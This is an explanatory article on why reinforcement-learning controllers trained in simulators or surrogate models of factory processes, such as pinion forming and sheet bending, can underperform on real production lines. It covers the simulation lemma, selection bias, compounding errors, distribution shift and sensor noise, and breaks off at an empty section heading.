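# Why reinforcement-learning controllers trained in a model of a factory can underperform on the real production line

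## Why are factory controllers trained in a model instead of on the line?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, receiving a score for its actions and gradually favouring those that score well. Engineers have applied it to rolling mills, injection moulding, polymer reactors and assembly robots, hoping for controllers that cope with changing materials and conditions better than fixed settings do. The program usually trains in a simulator, meaning any computer model in which it can act and see the result, rather than on the machine it will later run. Engineers then transfer what it has learned to the plant. If the model is wrong, the controller may score lower on the line than it did in the model, and may even do worse than whatever ran the machine before.

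### States, actions and rewards at a press

In sheet-metal bending, for example, a punch pushes a flat sheet into a V-shaped die. The metal springs back a little when the punch lifts, so the press has to overbend the sheet, or bend it past the target angle. The overbend needed depends on the metal, its thickness and the angle. In *Controlling Product Properties in Forming Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, Veitenheimer, Molitor and colleagues (2025) built a tool whose angle can vary between 80 and 110 degrees and let a reinforcement-learning program choose the overbend for each sheet.

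The *state* describes the situation before each decision, here the target angle and the sheet's thickness, elastic properties and strength properties. The *action* is the angle to which the press bends the sheet under load. After the sheet springs back, the controller receives the final angle and computes a *reward*, a single number that rises as the deviation from the target shrinks. The *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule that turns what the program observes into an action. The *agent* is the program that applies the policy and adjusts it. Training means repeating this loop and adjusting the policy to increase the rewards.

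One bend hardly affects the next, so this agent can deal with each sheet by itself. In many other processes an action has consequences for later steps. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, give the example of a bioreactor, where the choice of feed rate influences the whole course of cell growth and with it the quality of the final product. An agent therefore aims at the *return*, the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, write it as

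$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{t_f} \gamma^t R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $t_f$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. Raw material and surroundings vary at random, so the agent tries to maximise the average of $J$ over many runs.

### Exploration on a running line

A new agent usually starts with a random policy. Pan and colleagues judge that this alone would make learning directly on an industrial plant take a prohibitive amount of data. They add that early training in a model keeps safety violations out of the real plant. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the number of trial-and-error runs in the tens of thousands. At a press that makes a part every ten seconds, 30,000 trials would take about three and a half days of uninterrupted production,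 and much of the output would be scrap. At a reactor that finishes one batch a day, they would take 82 years.

Some tasks are hard to reverse, so a person has to step in after each real attempt, as *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026) notes. Most forming, cutting and joining operations are like this. *Container Unloading via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that a simulation cannot damage hardware or injure staff.

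People do experiment on production lines, though. At the lowest level of automation, most plants rely on PID controllers, which adjust a valve or heater according to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Above that level, the existing controller is often a person. In injection moulding, machine operators readjust the settings by trial and error or from experience, according to *Use of reinforcement learning for the automated optimisation*, a project description from the DFG, Germany's main public research funder. *Industrielles Reinforcement Learning zur Qualitätsregelung von Massivumformprozessen* (Hoppe, 2025) describes the same practice at Eichsfelder Schraubenwerk (ESW), a German firm that presses steel parts for cars. Unlike an untrained agent, an operator can make just a few trials, each a small change from settings that already work.

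Not every learned controller needs a simulator. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that robots on a live electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea, picked, inserted and soldered parts using learned controllers that needed less than 20 minutes of real data per task. But part of the learning was imitation. The developers ran a first version of the controller, looked for the states in which it failed, and recorded corrective demonstrations. Demonstrations require someone who can already show the robot what to do, so they help much less when the goal is to find settings that nobody has found yet.

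### Physics simulators, surrogates and digital twins

A physics simulator computes what a machine does from equations. For metal forming, this is usually a finite-element model, which divides the workpiece into small cells and solves the equations of deformation across them. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) state in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that no simulator is perfect, because each one simplifies the physics to limit the amount of computation. Even the simplified version is often too slow for training an agent, which takes thousands of simulated results.

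Engineers therefore use a surrogate model, a fast model fitted to data that replaces the slow or dangerous original. The data can come from the plant itself. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning* (2025) describes a surrogate for a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. The surrogate was fitted to about 27 million historical samples and maps 21 machine values to eight measured phases. On held-back data, it reached an R² of 0.9898, where R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. A surrogate of this kind captures behavior of the real machine that textbook equations leave out, but only for conditions in which the machine has already been run.

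Engineers can also fit the surrogate to a simulator. The surrogate can then cover any condition they choose to simulate, including ones that would wreck the machine, but it also inherits the simulator's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation* (2026) uses this approach for a laser process that builds up metal. It fits a regression model to finite-element results, freezes it, uses it to supply the agent's reward, and returns to the finite-element model for the final check. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (2026) also fits its surrogate to a detailed simulation, and treats that simulation as the environment the agent must learn to control. A final check against the simulator can expose errors in the surrogate but not in the simulator itself.

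A digital twin differs from all of these more in how it is maintained than in how it is built. ISO (2021), in its standard on digital twins for manufacturing, describes the twin as constantly updating operational and environmental data from the equipment or process it monitors, so a simulation calibrated once and then left alone does not qualify. The twin itself may use physics, a fitted model or a mixture of the two.

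### The pinion study, link by link

ESW forms pinions, which are small gear wheels, cold on a press that shortens a steel workpiece and widens part of it into a flange. Paranjape, Quader and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent for Multi-Objective Online Process Parameter Optimization of Manufacturing Processes*, wanted an agent that picks the press stroke so that the flange has the right radius and thickness, although a larger radius tends to mean a thinner flange. They ruled out training on the press because of the cost and the risk of damage, and they had no historical production data for this part, so they started from the physics of the process.

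Their finite-element model can be two-dimensional because the part is round. It treats the punch and die as perfectly rigid and represents the give of the whole machine with a single spring. To check the model, the team formed parts on a real press at two stroke lengths, with twenty repeats of each. They tuned the spring using the first length. At the second, 0.1 mm longer, simulation and measurement differed by less than 1%.

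This evidence comes from a real machine, but it covers few of the conditions that matter. The tool cooled to room temperature before every test, and the two strokes differed by only 0.1 mm. The percentage also makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. The agent's later optimum was a flange 3.93 mm thick, and 1% of that is about 0.04 mm, which is not negligible compared with a 0.1 mm change of stroke.

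The team then ran 600 simulations with different strokes, machine stiffnesses, tool temperatures and initial thicknesses. The first 81 covered every combination of three levels of these four inputs, and an algorithm chose the rest. According to Hoppe, each run took about three minutes, whereas a three-dimensional simulation took six hours. All 600 runs therefore took about 30 hours, while 600 three-dimensional simulations, run one after another, would have taken five months.

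Three minutes per trial is still too slow for training, so the team trained two neural networks to reproduce the simulated results, one for the radius and one for the thickness. On the 30% of runs that the team held back, R² was 0.97 for the radius and 0.99 for the thickness. Because R² is based on squared errors, a value of 0.97 still leaves a typical error of about 17% of the standard deviation of the radius (the square root of 0.03), and 0.99 leaves 10% for the thickness. Both R² values measure agreement with the finite-element model, so if that model is wrong about how a warm tool behaves, even a network with an R² of 1 would reproduce the error exactly.

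The agent trained on the two networks. It starts from a given combination of settings and changes it step by step. For each dimension, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 that increases as the predicted value nears the target. The steps therefore form a search for good settings and do not represent successive parts on a line. After 50 training episodes, the agent reached rewards of 0.864 for the radius and 0.866 for the thickness.

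Paranjape, Quader and colleagues report the policy's results for the pinion as predictions of the trained surrogates. They tested the policy from held-out starting points, but scored it with the same networks the agent had trained on. The abstract also mentions additional simulations as a check, which would use the finite-element model but still not a physical press.

The main result is a rise in process capability, the width of the tolerance band divided by six standard deviations of the product. It rose from 0.33 to 0.44 for thickness and from 0.32 to 0.38 for radius, or 25% and 16% less spread. Peterek and Paranjape (2024), in *Industrielles Reinforcement Learning zur Qualitätsregelung von Massivumformprozessen*, the final report of the software firm in the same project, call this gain theoretical. The pinion data were simulated, so even the "before" values describe the scatter of simulated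 parts rather than the work of ESW's setters.

The paper's section on integration in production describes only software, a cloud server that returns a recommendation in about 300 milliseconds. Hoppe, writing for the factory, reports that the policy never controlled the production line in a closed loop. The engineers could not link the force sensors in the tool to the press control, partly because another company had bought the supplier of the monitoring system, and partly because a cyberattack in November 2023 forced ESW to rebuild all its servers. Nobody had settled who would be responsible, and who would pay, if a command from the controller caused a collision. Peterek and Paranjape mention validation tests at ESW but give no results. Hoppe still considers closed-loop control feasible and says that ESW intends to bring it into series production.

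For Schomäcker, another partner in the project and a maker of leaf springs, the team built a model that sorted parts into good and bad with 95% balanced accuracy for one product, but the controller's recommendations did not work there. Peterek and Paranjape suspect that the error came from the quality labels, before any model was fitted. The factory had no direct record of quality, so the team had derived the labels from a rule that the firm's experts supplied.

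### Predicted return, real return and the controller already in place

A policy's *predicted return* is its return in the model it trained in, and its *real return* is its return on the physical system. From here on, the *sim-to-real gap* means the predicted return minus the real return. Definitions vary in the literature. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute difference in return the "performance gap" and use "reality gap" for differences between the simulated and real environments. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes sim-to-real gaps in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) defines the gap as the difference between the policy's real return and the best return any policy could achieve on the real system.

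That last definition suits a theorem better than a factory, where nobody knows the best achievable return. A factory can, however, measure what its existing controller earns, whether that is a setter, a fixed recipe or a PID loop. Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the predicted return of the new policy, $J_R(\pi)$ for its real return and $J_R(\pi_0)$ for the real return of the existing controller. Then

$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0) = \big[J_M(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)\big] - \big[J_M(\pi) - J_R(\pi)\big]$$

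A new policy can fall short of its predicted performance and still improve on the existing controller, because the change on the line equals the predicted improvement minus the sim-to-real gap. Suppose the existing controller earns 80 and the model predicts that the new policy will earn 95. If it earns 88 on the line, the gap is 7 and the factory gains 8. If it earns 74, the gap is 21 and the factory loses 6.

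A small gap between a policy's performance in the model and on the line does not by itself show that the policy is good, since a policy that scraps every part in both has a gap of zero. A policy with a large gap can still be usable. However, policies tend to do worse on the line than in the model, because training favours a high predicted return even when part of it comes from errors in the model (model exploitation).

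Only the predicted return is known for the pinion policy. That seems to be common in this field, since Veitenheimer and colleagues write that applications of reinforcement learning to forming are largely limited to simulation. They did, however, test their own bending agent on a real press. In simulations without material variation, the agent missed the target angle by 0.16 degrees on average. Its errors were larger on the press, and copper sheets in particular sprang back considerably more than it had predicted. The bends still came closer to the target than they would have with no compensation, although an experienced setter would be a harder baseline to beat.

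## How does a small prediction error become a worse policy?

The predicted return of a policy trained in a model depends on a long series of predictions, each of which can be slightly wrong. Engineers usually have some measure of the accuracy of single predictions, such as an R² on held-out data, and want to know what it implies for the return on the real line. The simulation lemma, a basic theorem of reinforcement learning, bounds the gap between the predicted and real returns. The predicted return is usually the higher of the two, which has to do with how training selects among policies and is not explained by the lemma.

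### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, a study of exploration, because they needed to know how accurate a model must be before an agent can plan with it. Their version limits the error in each individual transition probability. Later versions limit the error in the whole distribution of next states, which shortens the proof.

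Let $V(s)$ be a policy's expected return on the real line from state $s$ onwards, and $\hat V(s)$ the same policy's expected return in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. In every state, the model's reward is wrong by at most $e$, and its next-state probabilities are wrong by at most $d$ in *total variation*, the share of the probability that the model puts on the wrong next states.

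The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\,V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = \hat r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,\hat V(s')$$

Subtract the second equation from the first, then add and subtract $\gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,V(s')$. The difference splits into three parts:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \big[r(s) - \hat r(s)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

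The first part is the reward error, which is at most $e$. The second compares two averages of the same values $V(s')$. These lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the return from earning the top reward forever, so misplacing a share $d$ of the probability shifts the average by at most $dR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The third part is an average of the value error one step later. If $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state, this average cannot exceed $\Delta$. Together,

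$$\Delta \le e + \frac{\gamma d R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma \Delta$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

$$\Delta \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma d R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It is squared in the second term because the model can predict the wrong state at any of those steps, and each wrong state can affect all the rewards that follow, whereas an error in the predicted reward affects only its own step.

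Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $d = 0.01$, $e = 0$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. The model predicts rewards exactly and misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. Returns can range from 0 to 100, so the error bound of $0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.01^2 = 99$ excludes almost nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same model has a bound of 0.9 on returns that range from 0 to 10, which is tight enough to be useful. The lemma gives a reason to worry about long horizons, but it does not predict how large the error will be at those horizons.

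Part of the trouble lies in the proof. It allows the model to misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, and after 100 steps that adds up to all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the real and modelled distributions still overlap. At least a share $1-d$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-d)^t$ remains. With $R_{\max} = 1$, their bound is

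$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e}{1-\gamma(1-d)}$$

For the numbers above this comes to about 49.7, half the old figure.

Lobel and Parr give a two-state example that reaches this bound, so no tighter bound is possible from $e$ and $d$ alone. A factory version is a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs and has a 1% chance per step of a permanent breakdown. A model that leaves out the breakdown predicts a return of 100, but the real return is about 50.3. The gap is smaller on most lines, because someone clears the jam and production resumes.

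A factory would also struggle to estimate $d$, because it is the worst error over all states and actions, including those nobody has tried. For continuous quantities, total variation can also be large when a prediction is nearly right. If a surrogate predicts exactly 200.0 °C and the furnace always reaches 200.1 °C, the two distributions do not overlap, so $d = 1$.

### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

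So far the policy has been the same in both systems. Training also chooses the policy, and a wrong value does harm only if it changes that choice. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy on the real line and $\hat\pi$ the best policy in the model. With $J_R$ and $J_M$ for real and predicted return as before, the loss from installing $\hat\pi$ is

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) = \big[J_R(\pi^*) - J_M(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_M(\pi^*) - J_M(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J_M(\hat\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi)\big]$$

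The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well in the model as any other policy. The two outer brackets are value errors, one for each policy. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest value error, as Lobel and Parr note. It reaches that limit only if the model's value is too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one, each by the largest value error.

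The same argument works with the existing controller $\pi_0$ in place of $\pi^*$, so a factory that installs the model's best policy can be worse off than before by at most $2\Delta$. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, even the improved bound allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. It proves that practically every imperfect model is exploitable once the agent can adjust its policy continuously. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly despite their errors and cases in which every policy earns the same reward. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help.

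This is less alarming than it sounds. The theorem guarantees that a misranked pair exists, but the two policies may differ by a trivial amount, and training may never have to choose between them. It also covers only systems with finitely many states and actions. A second result in the paper addresses the size of the reversals. For rewards between 0 and 1, the model and reality cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than $\varepsilon$ as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

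$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/d}}{2}$$

With $d = 0.01$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, which is the value of one perfect step, $H$ is 11 steps. A controller that acts once a minute could look about eleven minutes ahead with this guarantee, which is little use for a process that takes hours to respond. Longer horizons may still work, but the model's accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it.

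### The best-looking setting

Predictions that are too high as often as too low can still lead to consistent disappointment. Suppose a process is known from long experience to yield 91% at its existing setting. Engineers use a surrogate model to compare twenty alternative settings, each of which would actually yield 90%. The surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so its prediction for any one alternative is right on average.

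The engineers pick the alternative with the highest prediction. The largest of twenty independent normal errors is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above zero, or 3.7 points, so the chosen alternative has a predicted yield of about 93.7%. That looks like a gain of 2.7 points over the existing setting, but on the line it yields 90%, a loss of 1 point. The engineers would almost always make this mistake, because at least one of the twenty alternatives has a predicted yield above 91% in more than 99.9% of such comparisons.

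Comparing more alternatives raises the winner's predicted yield without improving its actual yield. The predicted yield would average 95.0% with 100 alternatives of this kind and 96.5% with 1,000. A reinforcement-learning agent compares far more policies during training, but similar policies share most of their errors, so thousands of them may be equivalent to only a few dozen independent draws.

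*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where managers compare projects by their estimated value. The average disappointment, meaning how far the chosen option falls short of its estimate, is larger when the options are closer in true value. For three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, according to the article's 2007 correction, which replaces figures that a simulation mistake had made too low. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the best-looking option is the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. A surrogate can therefore be adequate for finding a large improvement but useless for finding the last half a percent, which is often all that remains on a line that experienced setters have already tuned.

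*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the same effect for policies trained in simulators whose physical parameters are uncertain, and calls it simulation optimisation bias. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the estimated return of policy $\pi$, which varies with the random errors in the simulator. Whatever those errors are, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any particular policy. Averaging over the errors preserves the inequality, so

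$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J(\pi)\Big] \ge \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\pi)\big]$$

The left-hand side is the average simulated return of the policy that scores highest in the simulator, and the right-hand side is the best true return if the estimates are unbiased.

An agent changes its policy in small steps, each in a direction that raises the predicted return, $J_M$. The predicted return is the real return, $J_R$, plus the sim-to-real gap, and the agent has no way to separate a gain in one from a gain in the other. Early in training, the policy is poor and has a lot of room for real improvement, so most of the gain will probably be real. Close to the best real policy, $J_R$ is nearly flat, so any slope that remains in $J_M$ comes mostly from the model's errors, and further training follows that slope. This is called model exploitation, and it can lower the real return while the training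 curve is still rising.

### Predictions built on predictions

In many processes the agent needs to know what will happen several steps ahead. A model that predicts one step at a time has to use each prediction as the input for the next, so its errors accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning in System Identification* (Martin H., Fernández and colleagues, 2022), a study from the energy company Repsol's research laboratory, identifies this accumulation as the most important difficulty in learning such models.

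Let $\epsilon$ be the largest one-step error and let $L$ be the factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two nearby states in one step (its Lipschitz constant). An existing error $E_k$ grows to at most $L E_k$ in the next step, and the new prediction adds up to $\epsilon$:

$$E_{k+1} \le L E_k + \epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad E_H \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

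The last form holds for $L \ne 1$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this growth rate and adds that rollouts amplify errors when the dynamics are not contractive ($L \ge 1$). Suppose a temperature model is wrong by at most 0.1 °C per step and runs for 50 steps. With $L = 0.9$, the error stays below 1 °C. With $L = 1$ it can reach 5 °C, and with $L = 1.1$ it can reach 116 °C.

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), Lambert, Pister and Calandra measured how prediction errors compound. They built a simple linear system with three state variables and one parameter that sets its stability, trained neural networks on 100 recorded runs and tested them on 100 others. In stable systems the error soon levelled off. It grew quickly in systems close to instability, and in unstable systems it became too large to plot. The system's stability affected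 the error more than the type of network or the training method did. The effect of the actions changed at random from run to run, so no network could have learned it. This made the test artificially hard and inflated the errors, but it does not explain why only the unstable systems diverged.

Whether a small prediction error shrinks or grows depends partly on the process being modelled. An oven with a constant heater setting drifts towards one temperature whatever its starting point, so an early error in the predicted temperature should shrink over time. In a reactor where heat speeds up the reaction that releases it, a small temperature error can grow.

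Prediction errors do not compound in every task. The agent for sheet-metal bending needs predictions only for the current sheet. This case corresponds to $\gamma = 0$ in the simulation lemma, which removes the transition term and leaves only the reward error $e$. The surrogates for the pinion also do not build on their own earlier predictions, so the main danger is choosing a setting whose predicted performance is too high.

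Where errors compound, developers often keep simulated runs short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the common practice of running learned models for fewer than about ten steps to the simulation lemma, whose error bound grows with the square of the horizon. But a short run may end before a slow consequence appears, such as a tool overheating after an hour.

### Moving away from the data

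The calculations above treat the one-step error as the same everywhere, but in a surrogate fitted to plant records it is smallest around the conditions the existing controller has produced. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for data-centre cooling systems in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*. Rule-based controllers run these systems within narrow limits, so years of logs may contain few distinct conditions. A policy that behaves differently produces combinations of states and actions that the logs don't contain, so the model has to extrapolate.

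This is distribution shift, and training tends to make it worse. The new policy starts close to the old one, and training gradually moves it away, toward behavior for which the model predicts higher returns. As the distance grows, fewer measurements support those predictions.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the simulation lemma that takes this into account. It uses the model's average error on the recorded data, which engineers can estimate, instead of the worst error in any state. It also adds a term for how much the new policy's actions differ from those of the policy that collected the data. A policy that copies the existing controller keeps this term at zero but improves nothing. A better policy has to act differently, and how differently it can reasonably act depends on the recorded data.

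Distribution shift also makes the selection problem worse. In a variant of the earlier example, ten of the twenty alternatives lie inside the range of the plant data, where the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and ten lie outside it, where the standard deviation is 4 points. All twenty still have a true yield of 90%. The alternative with the highest predicted yield comes from outside the data about 98% of the time, and its predicted yield averages about 96%. The search favors that region only because the surrogate's errors are larger there. Methods based on pessimism counteract this by reducing the predicted reward in such regions.

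A surrogate fitted to a simulator, like those for the pinion, can cover a wider range from the start, but the agent can still leave that range if its developers let it.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a surrogate by its average error on held-back data. Suppose the real yield is $91 - 0.05x^2$, where $x$ is the distance in degrees from the best temperature. Surrogate A predicts 3 points too much at every temperature. Surrogate B has an error of $0.3x$, so it is exact at the best temperature but predicts slightly too much at higher temperatures and slightly too little at lower ones. Within 5 degrees of the best temperature, B's average absolute error is 0.75 points, a quarter of A's.

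A still leads to the better decision. Its constant offset doesn't change the order of the settings, so the agent chooses $x = 0$ and gets a yield of 91. With B, the agent chooses $x = 3$, where B predicts a yield of 91.45 but the actual yield is 90.55. The loss is small because the yield falls slowly near its peak. An even flatter peak would increase the loss, however, because B's optimum would move farther from the true one. If the coefficient were 0.01 instead of 0.05, B's optimum would be 15 degrees away and would reduce the yield by 2.25 points.

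The offset is harmless only while engineers use the same surrogate to score every option. If they compare A's predicted yield of 93 with the existing setting's measured yield of 91, A appears better, even though its true yield is 90.

Errors near a limit can reduce the yield much more. Suppose the yield rises by 0.4 points per degree up to 91 at 200 °C, but above that the material scorches and the yield drops to 60. A surrogate that places the limit at 202 °C and is otherwise perfect is correct across 98% of the range from 150 to 250 °C. An agent trained on it will choose a temperature just under 202 °C, where the surrogate predicts a yield of nearly 91.8 but the line produces 60. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make the same point about sequential decisions in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*: a model can be 99% accurate on average and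 still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) tested how well a model's accuracy predicts control performance. The mismatch is that developers train the model to predict well but then use it to earn reward. The researchers trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They scored each model by its likelihood, or how probable it made the next states that actually occurred, and then measured the reward of a controller that planned with it.

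In one study, models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to produce higher reward, with many exceptions. On data spread across the whole range of states, likelihood and reward showed no clear relationship. Reward and predictive score also peaked at very different points in the training of the same model, so a developer who trains until the prediction error stops falling may miss the version that produces the highest reward.

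In another experiment, they took a single cart-pole model and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the controller's reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for a harmful change, the result shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. The comparison across thousands of ordinary models is better evidence on that question, though it comes from two simulated benchmarks and no industrial process. A later survey of the problem, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), reports that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions.

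Accuracy still matters, because the simulation lemma guarantees that a sufficiently small error everywhere leads to a small loss. But an average error gives states the same weight regardless of how much they affect the return. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that ignores the static predicts the scene badly but can still be perfect for control. They recommend measuring one-step errors in the states that the policies of interest visit, and weighting them by their effect on the return. For the pinion, this would mean reporting the surrogates' errors near the settings that the agent recommends, as well as an R² over all held-back runs.

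### When feedback corrects the error

On the production line, the policy receives new measurements. If they show that a furnace is colder than the model predicted, the policy can heat it more, so errors that would accumulate over 50 simulated steps need not accumulate in operation.

Suppose a furnace is 10 °C too cold, and the model predicts that one unit of heating raises the temperature by 1 °C when the real figure is 0.8 °C. A controller that applies 10 units without measuring again leaves the furnace 2 °C too cold. One that measures after each step and corrects the remaining error reduces the shortfall to 2 °C, then 0.4 °C, then 0.08 °C. With this feedback, the model's 25% overestimate of the heater's effect makes little difference to the final temperature.

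Even in this simple case, the controller cannot correct every modelling error. If a unit of heating raised the temperature by 2.5 °C, the same controller would overshoot by 15 °C, then undershoot by 22.5 °C, and get worse from there. Delay can also cause problems. If the heater is exactly as strong as modelled but each command takes effect one step later than the model assumes, the controller keeps reacting to a shortfall that it has already issued a command to correct. The furnace then swings between 10 °C too cold and 10 °C too hot for as long as it runs. A more cautious controller, which corrects only part of the difference each time, would settle down, but training in a model without the delay does not reward that caution.

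*Dream-MPC* (2026) offers some evidence that feedback helps. Its controller uses a form of model predictive control, which makes a short plan with a model, carries out the first step and then plans again from the new state. On a simulated two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short plans and constant replanning are probably responsible, but it did not test this by removing either one. The model may simply have been accurate for that task.

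Feedback works only when a measurement arrives in time to act on it. At the bending press, the final angle is not known until the sheet has sprung back, so a correction can help only the next sheet, and only if that sheet is similar. Feedback also cannot repair a cracked part or a spoiled batch.

Feedback control also corrects only deviations from a target. In the example with twenty alternatives, the surrogate was wrong about which setting gives the highest yield. A temperature controller would hold the chosen setting perfectly, and the yield would stay at 90%. Correcting this error requires measuring the yield itself, comparing it with the old setting's 91%, and being willing to return to that setting.

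## Where do the errors in a surrogate come from?

Errors in a surrogate arise because sensors are noisy, some states go unrecorded, plants run at few settings, operators react to what they see, and processes change after data collection ends. Collecting more data shrinks some of these errors but not others, depending on the cause. Several of these causes barely affect accuracy on held-back data, so developers can easily miss them.

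### Noise in the inputs

Suppose the quality $y$ of a product depends on a temperature $x$ through $y = \beta x$, with both measured from their averages. The sensor records $w = x + n$, where the noise $n$ averages zero and is unrelated to the temperature. With plenty of readings, an ordinary least-squares fit gives the slope

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(w,y)}{\mathrm{var}(w)} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)+\mathrm{var}(n)}$$

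Noise in the temperature readings widens their range without widening the range of quality, so the line fitted to predict quality from the readings is too flat. If the true temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the fitted slope is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 times the true slope.

Suppose one degree actually adds one unit of quality and the product is 2 units below target. The right correction is 2 degrees, but the surrogate predicts only 0.8 units per degree, so the agent commands 2.5 degrees. If the heater delivers exactly that, the quality ends up half a unit above target, an overshoot of 25%. Feedback would soon correct this in a furnace, but a press stroke can't be undone.

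The number of readings does not appear in the formula, and according to the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, the estimates stay wrong no matter how much data engineers collect. A more flexible model does not help either. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy points from a straight line. Its predictions were too flat by the same amount as those of linear regression. They were about 10% too flat when the inputs varied three times as much as the noise, and about 50% when the two varied equally. Penalising large weights, a common guard against overfitting, made no difference. The effect has no such simple formula for curved relationships.

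Testing on held-back data does not reveal the problem if the data come from the same sensor. The flatter line is then the best linear prediction of quality from a noisy reading, and the true, steeper line would score worse. The error does harm only when the agent uses the slope to decide how far to move the real temperature.

It can also shift the apparent optimum. Suppose the yield falls with the square of the distance from 200 °C, and the plant has run at temperatures normally distributed around 196 °C, with both standard deviations the same as before. The surrogate then puts the best temperature 4/0.8 = 5 degrees above the average instead of 4, at 201 °C.

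A model that predicts the next state from the present one takes the noisy reading as its input. Suppose 95% of any temperature deviation remains after one step in the furnace. If noise shrinks the fitted estimate by a factor of 0.8, the model puts that figure at 76%. A disturbance then halves in two to three steps in the model but takes 13 or 14 in the furnace. A policy trained in the model will learn to act as if disturbances fade quickly without correction.

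The bias disappears in a common case, where the log contains the set-point and the real temperature scatters around it at random. A straight-line fit to the set-points then gives the right slope. If the agent will command set-points, engineers therefore have a reason to fit the surrogate to set-points rather than sensor readings.

Otherwise they have to model the noise. Ting's correction treats each true input as an unknown and estimates it along with the network's weights. It requires knowing the size of the noise in advance, and works best when the noise is less than about half the spread of the inputs. *DISPCA* (2026), a method for fitting linear process models, allows for noise in both inputs and outputs, and the size of the noise can differ between sensors. It assumes errors at different times are unrelated, which fits electrical noise but not errors from a sensor that slowly gets dirty.

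### Noisy labels and rare laboratory samples

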